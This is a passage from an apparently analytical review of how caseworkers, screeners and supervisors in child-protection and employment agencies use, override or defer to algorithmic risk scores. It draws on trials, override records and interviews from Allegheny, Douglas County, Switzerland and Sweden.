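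*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

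These supervisors moved resources towards the children with the highest scores, whereas the Colorado teams did not. The two agencies used their scores for different decisions, which might explain the difference without any effect of rank. A screening team may know that a high-scoring child already has an open case, so another investigation would add little. A supervisor allocating attention among cases can respond to the same risk with more services.

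The fall in later reports is encouraging but ambiguous. Better services could have made children safer. But a child in foster care is also away from the home that prompted the first report, so a teacher or neighbour may have less to report even if the placement was unnecessary. Grimon and Mills's trial gives another reason for caution about this measure, because hospital records showed less harm while the total number of repeat reports barely changed. Repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from less reliable sources, such as schools, rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant.

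### Fear of missing the prediction

A trial in another public service shows how a supervisor might influence the use of a prediction without attending any meeting. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, used data from late 2013 and early 2014 to study 86 caseworkers at the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Each caseworker dealt with jobseekers individually and estimated how long each person would remain unemployed. The caseworkers then saw an algorithm's estimate for a randomly chosen half of the 3,183 jobseekers.

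The service wanted caseworkers to give early help to people who were likely to be unemployed for a long time, but they did nearly the reverse. When the algorithm predicted 90 days of unemployment or less, caseworkers who saw the prediction were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. Those jobseekers also found work sooner, with no sign that they had to accept lower pay.

Caseworkers without a prediction did not give extra meetings to people they expected to find work quickly, so a preference for easy cases does not explain why caseworkers with a prediction did. Arni and Körtner suggest that the prediction changed what a supervisor could blame caseworkers for. A caseworker can usually point to a difficult job market when someone is unemployed for a year, but that excuse sounds much weaker if the file contains a forecast of two months' unemployment.

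In their model, a caseworker might expect a jobseeker to need 100 days, and each unit of effort shortens this by a fixed proportion. If the supervisor treats the prediction as a deadline, a prediction of 80 days requires enough effort to cut the time by 20%, and a prediction of 60 days requires a cut of 40%. A prediction of 120 days requires no extra effort. If the caseworker privately expects 300 days, a 60-day deadline seems too hopeless to be worth trying to meet. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when the algorithm and the caseworker both expect a short spell, and this is roughly what happened.

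The trial did not measure this pressure. Supervisors monitored results, and in a survey 57% of caseworkers had supervisors who discussed performance measures with them without setting written targets. But the model assumes that supervisors saw the predictions and judged people by them, and Arni and Körtner did not vary whether supervisors could see them. A trial that hid the predictions from supervisors in half the cases would test this directly.

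Supervisors had a more visible influence on whether caseworkers used the system at all. Caseworkers had to fill in a questionnaire to generate each prediction, and early in the project they largely refused. They agreed only after supervisors issued instructions that made it almost compulsory. Supervisors' authority was quite effective at getting staff to use the system, but this does not show that it got them to examine the predictions.

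The better results in Colorado should not be credited to teamwork, because the Swiss caseworkers not only worked alone but also had a different task and much worse predictions. Their algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses. The caseworkers also stayed responsible for the jobseeker, while a screening team hands the family on to somebody else.

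### Developers as evaluators

The people who build these tools have often helped to evaluate them. Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, after building similar ones for Douglas County and for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Vaithianathan and one co-author also wrote the study of morning and afternoon teams. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) evaluates the Allegheny tool. Putnam-Hornstein co-leads the wider research programme on these tools.

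This involvement is a reason to examine the measures of success closely. Haim and Vaithianathan say that a policy based on the score would have performed better than the screening staff, because the score was better at predicting which children would be removed from home. This comparison is unfair because the developers trained the model to predict removals, while the staff were deciding whether a new report met the legal standard for a response. Removal is also a decision by the child protection system, so a model can predict it well by learning the system's usual practices, including bad ones.

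The Colorado trial has better safeguards. Grimon and Mills work at different institutions from the developers, registered the trial in advance and judged the tool mainly by hospital records that the developers did not have. The developers' centre, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, ran the software and supplied the scores and the random assignments. A coding error at the centre made the assignment depend on the number of siblings for some children, and Grimon and Mills corrected for this. The centre's 2019 methodology report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, described the evaluation as independent.

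### Better outcomes and missed errors

All of these studies compare having a score or prediction with not having one. None of them randomised who saw it first, who could override it or who led the discussion. Northampton's supervisors received the score because of their rank, but no group of caseworkers received it instead. In the Colorado trial, a supervisor was present whether or not the team had a score, so comparing the two groups cannot show the supervisor's effect.

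A better average outcome also doesn't prove that people caught the wrong scores. As in the earlier made-up example of a group and an individual, a team that catches fewer misleading scores could still have better outcomes in a trial if it uses good scores to correct more of its own mistakes. That team's procedures might be the right choice for children for now, but they would protect the agency poorly if the model deteriorated and misleading scores became more common.

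The Swiss trial produced good outcomes without good oversight. Some jobseekers found work faster because caseworkers reacted to predictions that contained almost no information. The extra meetings presumably helped, and would have helped just as much if the service had chosen those people at random.

It is also difficult to say which scores were wrong. In the Colorado tool, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal within two years, so most children with that score would stay at home even if the score was accurate. A reviewer can catch a score that is based on a mistaken record or doesn't reflect something important in the new report. To count those cases, researchers would need people who had not seen the team's decision to review the files again.

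The software used in existing trials can already hide the scores for half the families, so it could also show a score to the lead alone on some days and to the whole team on others, or withhold it until each member has entered a private view. Hospital visits would be a poor outcome measure for comparing these arrangements, because a trial with 4,681 children could only just detect the effect of having a score at all, and detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many children. Researchers could compare the arrangements much sooner by using the private views, the final decisions and a later review of the files.

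## Override records from deployed systems

Most public bodies will never run a randomised trial, but many record when staff depart from an AI system's recommendation. These records cover thousands of real decisions by staff working under their usual managers. The simplest measure is the override rate, but it doesn't show how many errors a team catches. The hypothetical Teams A and B in the first section had the same override rate, although Team A caught four times as many errors.

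A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff override 5% of them. If all 50 overrides correct an error, 50 wrong decisions remain. If staff override at random, about five overrides correct an error and the other 45 reverse correct recommendations. The agency then makes about 140 wrong decisions, 40 more than if it had banned overrides.

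The audit of VioGén, the Spanish police system, also implies an override rate of 5%. At that rate, officers could have caught every error if VioGén was wrong 5% of the time, but at most a quarter of the errors if it was wrong 20% of the time.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave researchers an unusual chance to find out which recommendations were wrong.

### How Allegheny County's tool sets a default

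State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, such as sexual abuse or bodily injury. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which make up about four in five reports and include neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the household in the county's records and then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016.

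The current model estimates each child's chance of removal from home within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses only the highest score in the household, so one child's score can determine the recommendation for all the siblings.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes the screening rules in force since October 2019. If the score is at least 18 and any child is 16 or younger, a "high-risk protocol" sets the default to screen in. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" sets the default to screen out. Under either protocol, the screener sees the protocol's name instead of the score, so they can't tell a household that scores 18 from one that scores 20. For all other reports, the screener sees the score and there is no default.

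According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, either default stands unless an intake supervisor overrides it. Rittenhouse and colleagues agree about the high-risk default but say that a screener can investigate a low-risk report without a supervisor's approval. They also say that supervisors already reviewed screeners' recommendations before the county had the tool, so following a default may still involve a routine sign-off. The asymmetry is therefore clearest in the high-risk protocol, where a screener needs special permission only to close the report.

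This makes disagreement time-consuming for the screener. For example, if each request took 20 minutes and the supervisor agreed to half of them, the screener would spend 40 minutes on average per successful override. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Most of the benefit goes to the family, who avoid an unnecessary investigation, and to an investigator, who has one fewer case.

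The county may be happy to discourage overrides this way. The permission rule in the theory section let more of the system's errors through, but here those errors are needless investigations rather than children left in danger. The rule also prevents a tired screener from closing a dangerous case alone.

### A fault that erased families' histories

For more than a year after the launch, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros. As a result, the model could score a family with a long record as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

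The study used data from January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports about families already under investigation and reports without a score, which left 27,575 child records from 11,802 reports. The rules were slightly different then. The displayed score combined the risk of removal with the risk of another report, and a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, though screeners could still close a flagged report with a supervisor's approval.

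Screeners used the tool, but they did not follow its scores automatically. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the reports that deserved a flag. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others.

The investigations suggest that the screeners had noticed a real difference between the families. Among investigated families with displayed scores in this range, more than half of those whose score was too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the rest. Investigators never saw the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

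The evidence on wrong flags is less impressive. Screeners and supervisors let 66% of all flagged reports go to investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people were less likely to follow wrong recommendations even when overriding them required approval. The figures support this, but more than half of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation. Some of those reports may have deserved one anyway, because the county also investigated many reports that had no flag.

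### A second analysis of the same fault

In 2022, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer analysis with nearly the same title as their earlier paper. It used regression to control for the month, the type of allegation and the individual call worker. Its appendix gives enough detail to sort the 10,946 reports from after the launch by whether the flag appeared and whether it should have.

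| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault hid more than two-thirds of the flags that screeners should have seen, but it created only 41 false ones. The fault therefore gives a lot of evidence about errors of omission and very little about errors of commission.

Staff did well at avoiding errors of omission, screening in about the same share of the reports that deserved a flag whether or not the flag appeared. At a given correct score, the odds of screening in a report were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. Erasing a family's history changes the score only if there is some history to erase, so the difference may arise because the affected families were at greater risk than others with the same correct score. Once investigated,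 they had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

The equal screening rates also suggest that having to ask a supervisor did not strongly discourage staff from closing reports. If it had, they should have closed a smaller share of the 891 reports with a flag than of the 1,958 without one. But these are raw figures, and if the reports that lost their flags were more serious, that difference could have hidden an effect of the approval rule.

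To measure errors of commission, Fogliato and colleagues compared reports with a mistaken flag to similar reports without one. The mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 71%. They call this a slight tendency towards automation bias where closing a report required a supervisor's approval. The evidence is only suggestive, because the probability of a gap this large by chance was 2%, which misses the 1% threshold they had set, and the estimate depends on 41 false flags.

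Even a firm result would leave the supervisor's role unclear, because a flag both signals that the tool rated the case very serious and makes the case harder for the screener to close. Separating these effects would require some flags that carry the warning without the approval rule.

The two papers are compatible, although they seem to conflict. The 2020 paper compared mistaken flags with flags in general, and the 2022 paper compared them with no flag. Staff seem to have taken a mistaken flag less seriously than a correct one but more seriously than no flag. Neither paper independently confirms the other, since both analyse the same fault in the same office. The overall screening-in rate also differs between them. It is about 45% in the earlier paper, but 63% before the launch and 57% afterwards in the later one. The researchers presumably selected or counted reports differently, so none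 of the exact percentages deserves much weight.

### Which errors the screeners could see

Unlike many overseers, the screeners could check the correct history. The fault affected the model's inputs but not the county's record system, which screeners could open. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. Both papers raise the question of whether staff hired later would do as well.

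Somebody could demonstrate these errors with a document, like the missed report under a misspelled surname in the earlier example. A score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the same model would have produced with the right data. The fault therefore provides no evidence about whether a screener would notice the model misjudging a family whose records are accurate.

In an older case from Maryland, people had miscalculated the sentences that guidelines recommended to judges. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway and others, which found that judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Allegheny's screeners did roughly the reverse, correcting scores that were too low while perhaps following flags that were too severe.

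One explanation is that people are more willing to correct an error when the correction is also the safer choice for them. A screener takes little personal risk by investigating a family with a low score, while closing a flagged report could have very bad consequences. This explanation fits the Maryland judges less obviously, and neither study tested it.

### What happened after the overrides

The most recent figures come from the county evaluation and cover late October 2019 to October 2020. Each case links a child to one report or a cluster of reports made close together. Staff went against the default by closing 18% of the 5,113 cases under the high-risk protocol and investigating 19% of the 1,741 cases under the low-risk protocol. Both rates are approximate because the counts include some families who already had an open case, for whom the county had separate rules.

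Earlier figures for high-risk overrides are higher. The 2020 paper implies a rate of 34%, and the county's summary cites an early study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory flags. The model, the protocol and the way of counting all changed in the meantime, so the lower recent figures don't necessarily mean that staff became more willing to follow the tool.

The evaluation also followed the children for 180 days, so the tables in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince provide a partial check on the quality of the overrides.

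| Default | What staff did | Cases | Child removed from home within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Followed it | 4,185 | 9.3% |
| Investigate | Closed the report | 928 | 2.8% |
| Close | Followed it | 1,402 | 0.3% |
| Close | Investigated | 339 | 2.7% |

Among high-risk children, those whose reports staff closed were less than a third as likely to be removed as those staff investigated. Among low-risk children, those staff investigated were about nine times as likely to be removed as those whose reports they closed. Staff may have been very good at choosing which defaults to override, but even random overrides could produce this pattern, because children are usually removed as a result of an investigation.

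A comparison with the period before the tool is more informative. In that period, staff closed 49% of the reports that the later model would have classed as high-risk, and 7.1% of the children in those closed reports were removed within 180 days. With the default in place, staff closed far fewer high-risk reports, and the removal rate for children in the closed reports fell to 2.8%. For high-risk children whose reports staff investigated, the rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.3%.

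This is the most encouraging evidence in these records for requiring a supervisor's approval. The rule may have stopped the worst closures while letting safer ones through. However, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the pandemic and the policy changes that came with the tool. The figures also do not show whether supervisors refused bad requests or screeners stopped making them.

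Investigating against the low-risk default produced more modest results. About 16% of the 339 investigated cases, or 54, led to services or to a link with an open or reopened case. If staff had followed the default every time, the county would have missed those families, at least until somebody reported them again. The other 285 investigations led to no further action. Whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary investigation does to a family.

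### Discretion and racial disparities

A supervisor's discretion can also affect which families the county investigates. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, found that Black children were more likely to be screened in than white children with the same score. After the county began using the tool, the gap in the top tenth of scores shrank by 8.8 percentage points from an initial 10.6. Most reports in this range fall under the high-risk protocol, so the researchers conclude that the protocol played an important part in narrowing the gap.

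In the 2022 override study, staff reduced the overall racial disparity by departing from the score. They screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of nine points. If the county had simply investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points. A default can narrow a disparity among high-scoring families, but it doesn't follow that discretion causes the overall disparity or that a stronger default would remove it.

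Both analyses use the final decision, so they cannot show whether supervisors were as willing to approve a closure for a Black family as for a white one.

### When departures make things worse

Sweden's public employment service gives its caseworkers a more direct power to disagree. An algorithm estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends either independent job search or a support programme. A caseworker at a central office then meets the jobseeker remotely and makes the decision. Caseworkers who depart from a specific programme recommendation must record a reason.

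Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied these decisions using data from 2022. Jobseekers choose a meeting time without knowing which caseworker they will see, and the service assigns caseworkers to meetings more or less at random. Caseworkers who often departed from the recommendations and those who seldom did were therefore likely to see similar jobseekers, so she could compare the two groups.

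Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm did harm on average. The service wants to reserve programmes for the people who most need them, so those it leaves to search alone should be the ones most likely to find work anyway. Rambjer estimates that the employment rate in this group was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm by this measure. Employment was also lower among the jobseekers of caseworkers who departed from it more often.

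Poor judgement does not seem to be the whole explanation. When caseworkers recorded choosing independent search because jobseekers were likely to find work, those jobseekers did better than a randomly chosen group would have. Rambjer therefore suspects that caseworkers often had other aims. For example, they gave native Swedes more programme places than the algorithm recommended, which reduced a bias in favour of immigrants but lowered employment among natives.

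The recorded reasons made this analysis possible, which is a good argument for requiring them. They still need to be tested against outcomes, as Rambjer tested them, because caseworkers' memories may be no more reliable than those of the pilots in Mosier's experiment.

The Swedish findings should make agencies wary of treating a high override rate as proof of healthy oversight. Rambjer cites a similar result from the US criminal justice system, where Angelova and colleagues found in 2023 that judges' discretion over algorithmic recommendations reduced predictive accuracy on average. A caseworker who only has a different impression of a jobseeker may have less to add than Allegheny's screeners, who could consult records that the faulty scores had left out.

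Override rates also cannot be used to rank the police, the county and the employment service by how often their staff disagree with a system. Allegheny's 18% applies only to reports with a high-risk default. A report with a score of 14 has no default, so no decision the screener makes on it can count as an override. The VioGén figure covers a different kind of recommendation, an unknown share of which were wrong.

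### Why staff might rarely override

A low override rate may simply mean that the advice is good. A blind review of a random sample of files where staff followed the advice would test this, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of accepted recommendations are wrong, 200 files will contain only about four errors.

Staff may also be too busy to disagree. If so, they should override less often on days with many calls, and the computer logs should show them opening fewer records. This day-to-day variation would be a better test than the noticeable drop in reports in Allegheny after the pandemic began in 2020. A rise in overrides at that point would have suggested that staff had been short of time before, but the kinds of report probably changed too, because children were out of school and away from their teachers.

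Fear of blame should make staff reluctant to close high-risk reports but willing to investigate low-risk ones, because people are much more likely to question a closed report after a child dies than a needless investigation. Allegheny's two override rates, 18% and 19%, are nearly equal. This is weak evidence against fear, because nobody knows how many defaults were wrong in each direction, and some screeners described pressure to follow the tool in interviews mentioned in the county's own summary. Comparing overrides just before and after news of a child's death would be more informative.

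The effect of approval rules is the hardest to isolate, because agencies usually apply them to the most serious cases. Comparing reports that score 17 with those that score 18 may not solve this problem. Fogliato and colleagues caution that families just above and below the threshold can differ in important ways.

A change to Allegheny's low-risk protocol could also help show whether defaults affect screeners' decisions. Until 26 October 2019, the protocol covered households with a score of 10 or less in which every child was at least 12 years old. The county then raised the maximum score to 12 and lowered the minimum age to seven. A report about an eight-year-old with a score of 9, which previously had no default, now had a default to close. If screeners investigated fewer of these newly covered reports after the change, the new default would be a likely cause. The comparison would have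 to account for another screening rule that the county dropped at the same time, and for screeners no longer seeing the score.

An override rate does not show how supervisors use their power, because it counts only the requests they approve. Suppose staff override 180 of 1,000 high-risk defaults. Screeners may have made 180 requests and had them all approved, or made 400 and had 220 refused. In the first case, the supervisor might be approving requests without reading them, or the screeners might ask only when they are certain. In the second, the supervisor might be catching bad requests or blocking good ones. To find out, the county would have to record every refused request and later check what happened to the family.

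## Recordings and interviews from teams at work

Override records show what an office decided, but not what anyone said beforehand. A junior employee may have argued against the AI's score and lost, or kept quiet. To find out which, researchers have to watch the team or record it.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Soon after the county introduced its risk score, it filmed 52 meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Recordings of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, were usable. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. The paper does not give the number of reports for which a score was displayed, so rates can't be calculated from its examples.

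### Discussing first and looking at the score afterwards

The county told teams to leave the score until the end. They first looked up the family's history, including any court records, then read the new report and discussed it. Once they had reached an initial view, teams with access opened the score and considered it in their final decision. Eiermann and colleagues found that the teams followed this order closely.

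The procedure makes people commit to a view of the evidence before the model's score can influence them. It has some of the advantages of parallel review, since the team and the model reach their answers separately, but the team already has a position to defend when the score appears. Natali and colleagues had a similar worry about the puzzle-solving teams that talked before seeing the AI system's answer.

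Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, though some reports took one minute and others 40. They spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the report and just under three on the initial discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score.

The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial, in another Colorado county, heard the allegation, then the score, and then discussed the case. Notes from those meetings suggested that the score changed what people talked about. In Douglas County, teams saw the score after most of their discussion was over. This might be one reason the score seems to have had less influence there, but nobody has compared the two procedures in the same office.

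### How teams reacted

When a score agreed with the team's decision, the team acknowledged it and moved on. One caseworker said a low score "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question a score that agreed with the team.

Teams got little help from scores in the middle of the 1–20 scale. One team that was unsure about a complicated report opened the score, saw an 8 and was still unsure. A caseworker elsewhere called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. The teams discussed only the score, although they could have used these percentages to decide how much risk justified an investigation.

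Teams paid the most attention to scores that contradicted their own judgment, though mainly to explain them away. In some meetings, caseworkers guessed the score before looking and expected families with long histories to score high. One guessed 8 and decided to "stick with 8" after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad".

Many of the explanations were reasonable. The model used nothing from the current report, so it could not account for a new injury. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight. In four cases, teams closed reports despite the score because social workers were already in contact with the family or because the parents already had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

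Other explanations rested on guesses about how the model worked. All the caseworkers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used. One suggested that a score was low because the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge. The model did not use parents' criminal records, so the charge could not have affected the score. The caseworker may still have been right that the score was low because the family had little history, but nobody checked.

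Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider cuts on the child that might have come from scratching but that nobody could rule out as abuse. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with closing the report, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open case to suggest combining the two.

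In both cases, the score gave one person a reason to reopen a discussion that the group had finished. A score could do the same for a junior who does not want to be alone in raising doubts, because pointing at a number is easier than contradicting a colleague. This is speculation, since the paper does not give the rank of either caseworker. Both changes were also towards more investigation, and there is no example of a low score leading a team to close a report it had meant to investigate.

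The statistical evidence is weaker than the transcripts. Eiermann and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an investigation change with each extra point on the score. They found no significant association (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04), but the estimate is imprecise. A report that scored 15 could have had anything from just over a third to nearly twice the odds of an investigation of one that scored 5.

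They treat the lack of association between scores and investigations as confirmation that scores rarely made caseworkers reconsider. The association is a poor test of that, because a team that never saw the score could still investigate high-scoring children more often if it noticed the same troubling history that the model used. A missing association is at least as much evidence that the team's reasons for investigating differ from the model's predictions. It would be more informative to compare the association in meetings where the team saw the score with that in meetings where it did not.

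### Worrying about a supervisor's review

Hierarchy appears directly in the transcripts once, when a team that wanted to close a report worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision in a later review "because of the score". The score mattered because the team imagined what the supervisor would think, even without the supervisor saying anything.

Suppose a team wants to close 40 reports with high scores, and its supervisor would reverse ten of those decisions. If the team can guess which ten, it may send them for investigation itself to avoid an argument. The supervisor then reverses nothing, and the records show no disagreement. A more nervous team that expects review might change 20 decisions to be safe, twice as many as the supervisor would have reversed.

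The people in this example can follow the score without trusting it. The team may think it is wrong, and the supervisor may agree but dread having to explain why the report was closed if the child is later hurt. Each person follows the score because of how the decision would look to someone more senior. Training staff to be sceptical of the model would not solve this, because they are already sceptical.

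Expecting a review can also make a team more careful if the supervisor usually asks what the team found in the file, because the best way to prepare is to read it. But if the supervisor usually asks why the team went against the score, the team can most easily prepare by following the score.

One remark in 207 reports doesn't show how common this worry was. It may have been rare, or so familiar that people seldom mentioned it. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that teams would have deferred to the score more if they had expected routine challenges from supervisors. The team that made the remark also seems to have kept its decision, since neither of the two documented changes involved a supervisor.

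### Ignoring a score is not the same as checking it

The Douglas County teams read the evidence themselves and did not defer to the system, but that is not enough for good oversight if a team dismisses every score it disagrees with.

In a made-up example, a team and a model assess the same 100 reports and disagree about 20. The team is right about 12 of these, and the model is right about the other 8. They agree about the remaining 80, but both are wrong about 4 of them.

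| What the team does when the score disagrees | Wrong scores rejected (of 16) | Correct scores rejected (of 84) | Wrong decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the score | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Always dismisses the score | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Goes back to the file | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The dismissive team would have made the same decisions without a score. It catches more of the model's errors than the team that goes back to the file, but it makes more wrong decisions because it never corrects its own mistakes.

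Whether a team is checking a surprising score depends on what its members do after they see it. The team that messaged its colleagues about the open case was checking, and so was the team that looked again at the child's cuts. A team that only remarks on its surprise and moves on is not checking. A team that closed a report of neglect despite a score of 19 is harder to classify. A caseworker pointed out that the child had soap, had got home from school and did not appear to be malnourished. These facts came from the case, but the team used them to defend a decision it had already made, and they have little bearing on the family history that probably produced the score.

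None of the three approaches catches the four errors that the team and the model share, because nothing prompts anyone to look again. Such errors are quite likely when a family has no earlier reports. The model has little data and gives a low score, the team finds nothing in the records either, and the two results seem to confirm each other. To find these errors, an agency would have to review some of the cases in which everyone agreed.

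### Who was speaking

The recordings are not enough to determine whether senior staff steered the discussions. The researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting, for instance by their clothing, but could not follow anyone from one meeting to the next, and the paper does not analyse remarks by rank. A remark such as "Sounds about right" might come from a manager closing the discussion or from a junior colleague going along with it. Other researchers probably cannot use the transcripts to find out, because the agreement with the county forbids sharing them and requires that they be destroyed when it ends.

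The findings also come from one county in the early days of its tool. Staff who are still getting used to a score may ignore it or discuss it more than they will after five years. They knew about the cameras, and one told a colleague that researchers were watching them. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that staff censored themselves much, because staff chatted freely about their personal interests, but they may still have avoided contradicting their boss on camera.

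### What staff in Allegheny County said and did

Researchers visited Allegheny County's hotline office in July 2021, when staff had been using their tool for about five years. The researchers watched staff at work and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Two papers draw on these visits, so they are not independent evidence, although they leave rather different impressions.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) emphasises workers' independent judgement. Four screeners and one supervisor said they did not treat the algorithm's score as a starting point. Another supervisor said that a score of 16 did not oblige the office to investigate, and that staff relied on "real" information instead of numbers.

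*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes pressure on staff to follow a decision-support tool. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default, which was to investigate reports rated high-risk. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgement.

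The way the county's tool works makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. A score of 16 has no default decision attached, so a supervisor who ignores it breaks no rule and isn't counted as overriding the tool. The monthly meetings were about the highest scores, for which closing a report requires a supervisor's approval. Staff may have felt free to use their own judgment with most scores but felt watched when they handled the highest ones.

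Supervisors felt the pressure too. In one anonymous account, apparently from a supervisor, a screener asks whether they have to send a high-risk report with a minor allegation for investigation. The supervisor talks it through, aware that the analytics team might accuse the office of not using the tool. The supervisor has the formal power to support a sceptical junior, but also a reason not to do so very often. Studies that compare only juniors with their immediate boss would miss this pressure.

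Investigators pushed in the opposite direction, complaining to one supervisor about having to investigate weak cases. They could not see the score, so the supervisor could not easily explain the decision to them. The researchers watched the same supervisor close a report with a score of 13, partly to spare the investigators. Closing it did not override a default or a high score, but the decision depended on workload as well as the evidence about the child.

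Staff also became less willing to speak up. To override a high-risk default, they had to write down their reasons, which the tool's designers hoped would encourage reflection and produce useful feedback. Some said they had received replies explaining why the score was right, and a few stopped giving feedback. They told Kawakami and colleagues that they now had fewer critical discussions about the tool and thought they disagreed with it less than before. An agency that saw only a falling override rate could easily mistake it for growing trust.

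But the visits also produced some of the best examples in this literature of staff checking a tool's output. One screener described a case in which the score seemed high because the records included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the tool. The researchers also watched a screener decide to override a low-risk default because a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine, and an earlier report had made a similar allegation.

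The official procedure involved only one screener and one supervisor, but colleagues often helped. Staff worked close together in an open office, overheard each other's calls and asked for second opinions. One supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 that nothing on the page seemed to justify. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these conversations reduced individual biases, but did not test this. They also note that a few supervisors made most of the final decisions, and that staff consulted each other inconsistently, mostly when they were already unsure. Someone who was confident but mistaken would therefore probably not ask for a second opinion.

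### When people's accounts don't match their behaviour

One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her see a high score and change her recommendation from closing a report to investigating it. She said she had to recommend an investigation, although the score was not high enough to trigger the default.

This is one person and one report, but it is a good reason not to take people's word for how little a score affects them. The screener may have forgotten similar cases or not counted them, because she felt she was following a rule instead of changing her mind. If so, the pressure attached to the highest scores also applied to scores the rule did not cover.

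Interviews may underestimate deference. Thea Snow interviewed frontline officials about algorithmic tools, and The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing* summarises her results. Officials most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often avoided it, and rarely deferred to it. That may be accurate, but it is also what conscientious professionals would want to believe about themselves.

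In Douglas County, what caseworkers said about the score matched their decisions better than in Allegheny County. One said that a surprising score "for the most part" did not change their thinking, and the transcripts contain very few such changes. Douglas County told its staff that the score did not require any particular decision, while Allegheny County had defaults, written justifications and a team that monitored overrides. Staff in both counties found middling scores unhelpful and were sceptical about how the model treated a family's history. Since their opinions of the tools were quite similar, the rules around the tools may account for much of the difference in behaviour, but with only two counties to compare, this is only a plausible explanation.

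Experience might also matter. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of decisions at a child-abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. The paper calls the second group "senior", meaning more experienced rather than higher in rank. The newer staff may have deferred to the scores, or the experienced staff may have had their own habits, since they were also far more likely to send reports for investigation.

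### Using a score to persuade the boss

So far, hierarchy has mostly made staff reluctant to disagree with a score, but Danish caseworkers described a use for AI advice that works the other way. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop where about 35 caseworkers, some from job centres, discussed an imaginary jobseeker with arthritis and early signs of depression. They voted on which decisions an algorithm should make or advise on.

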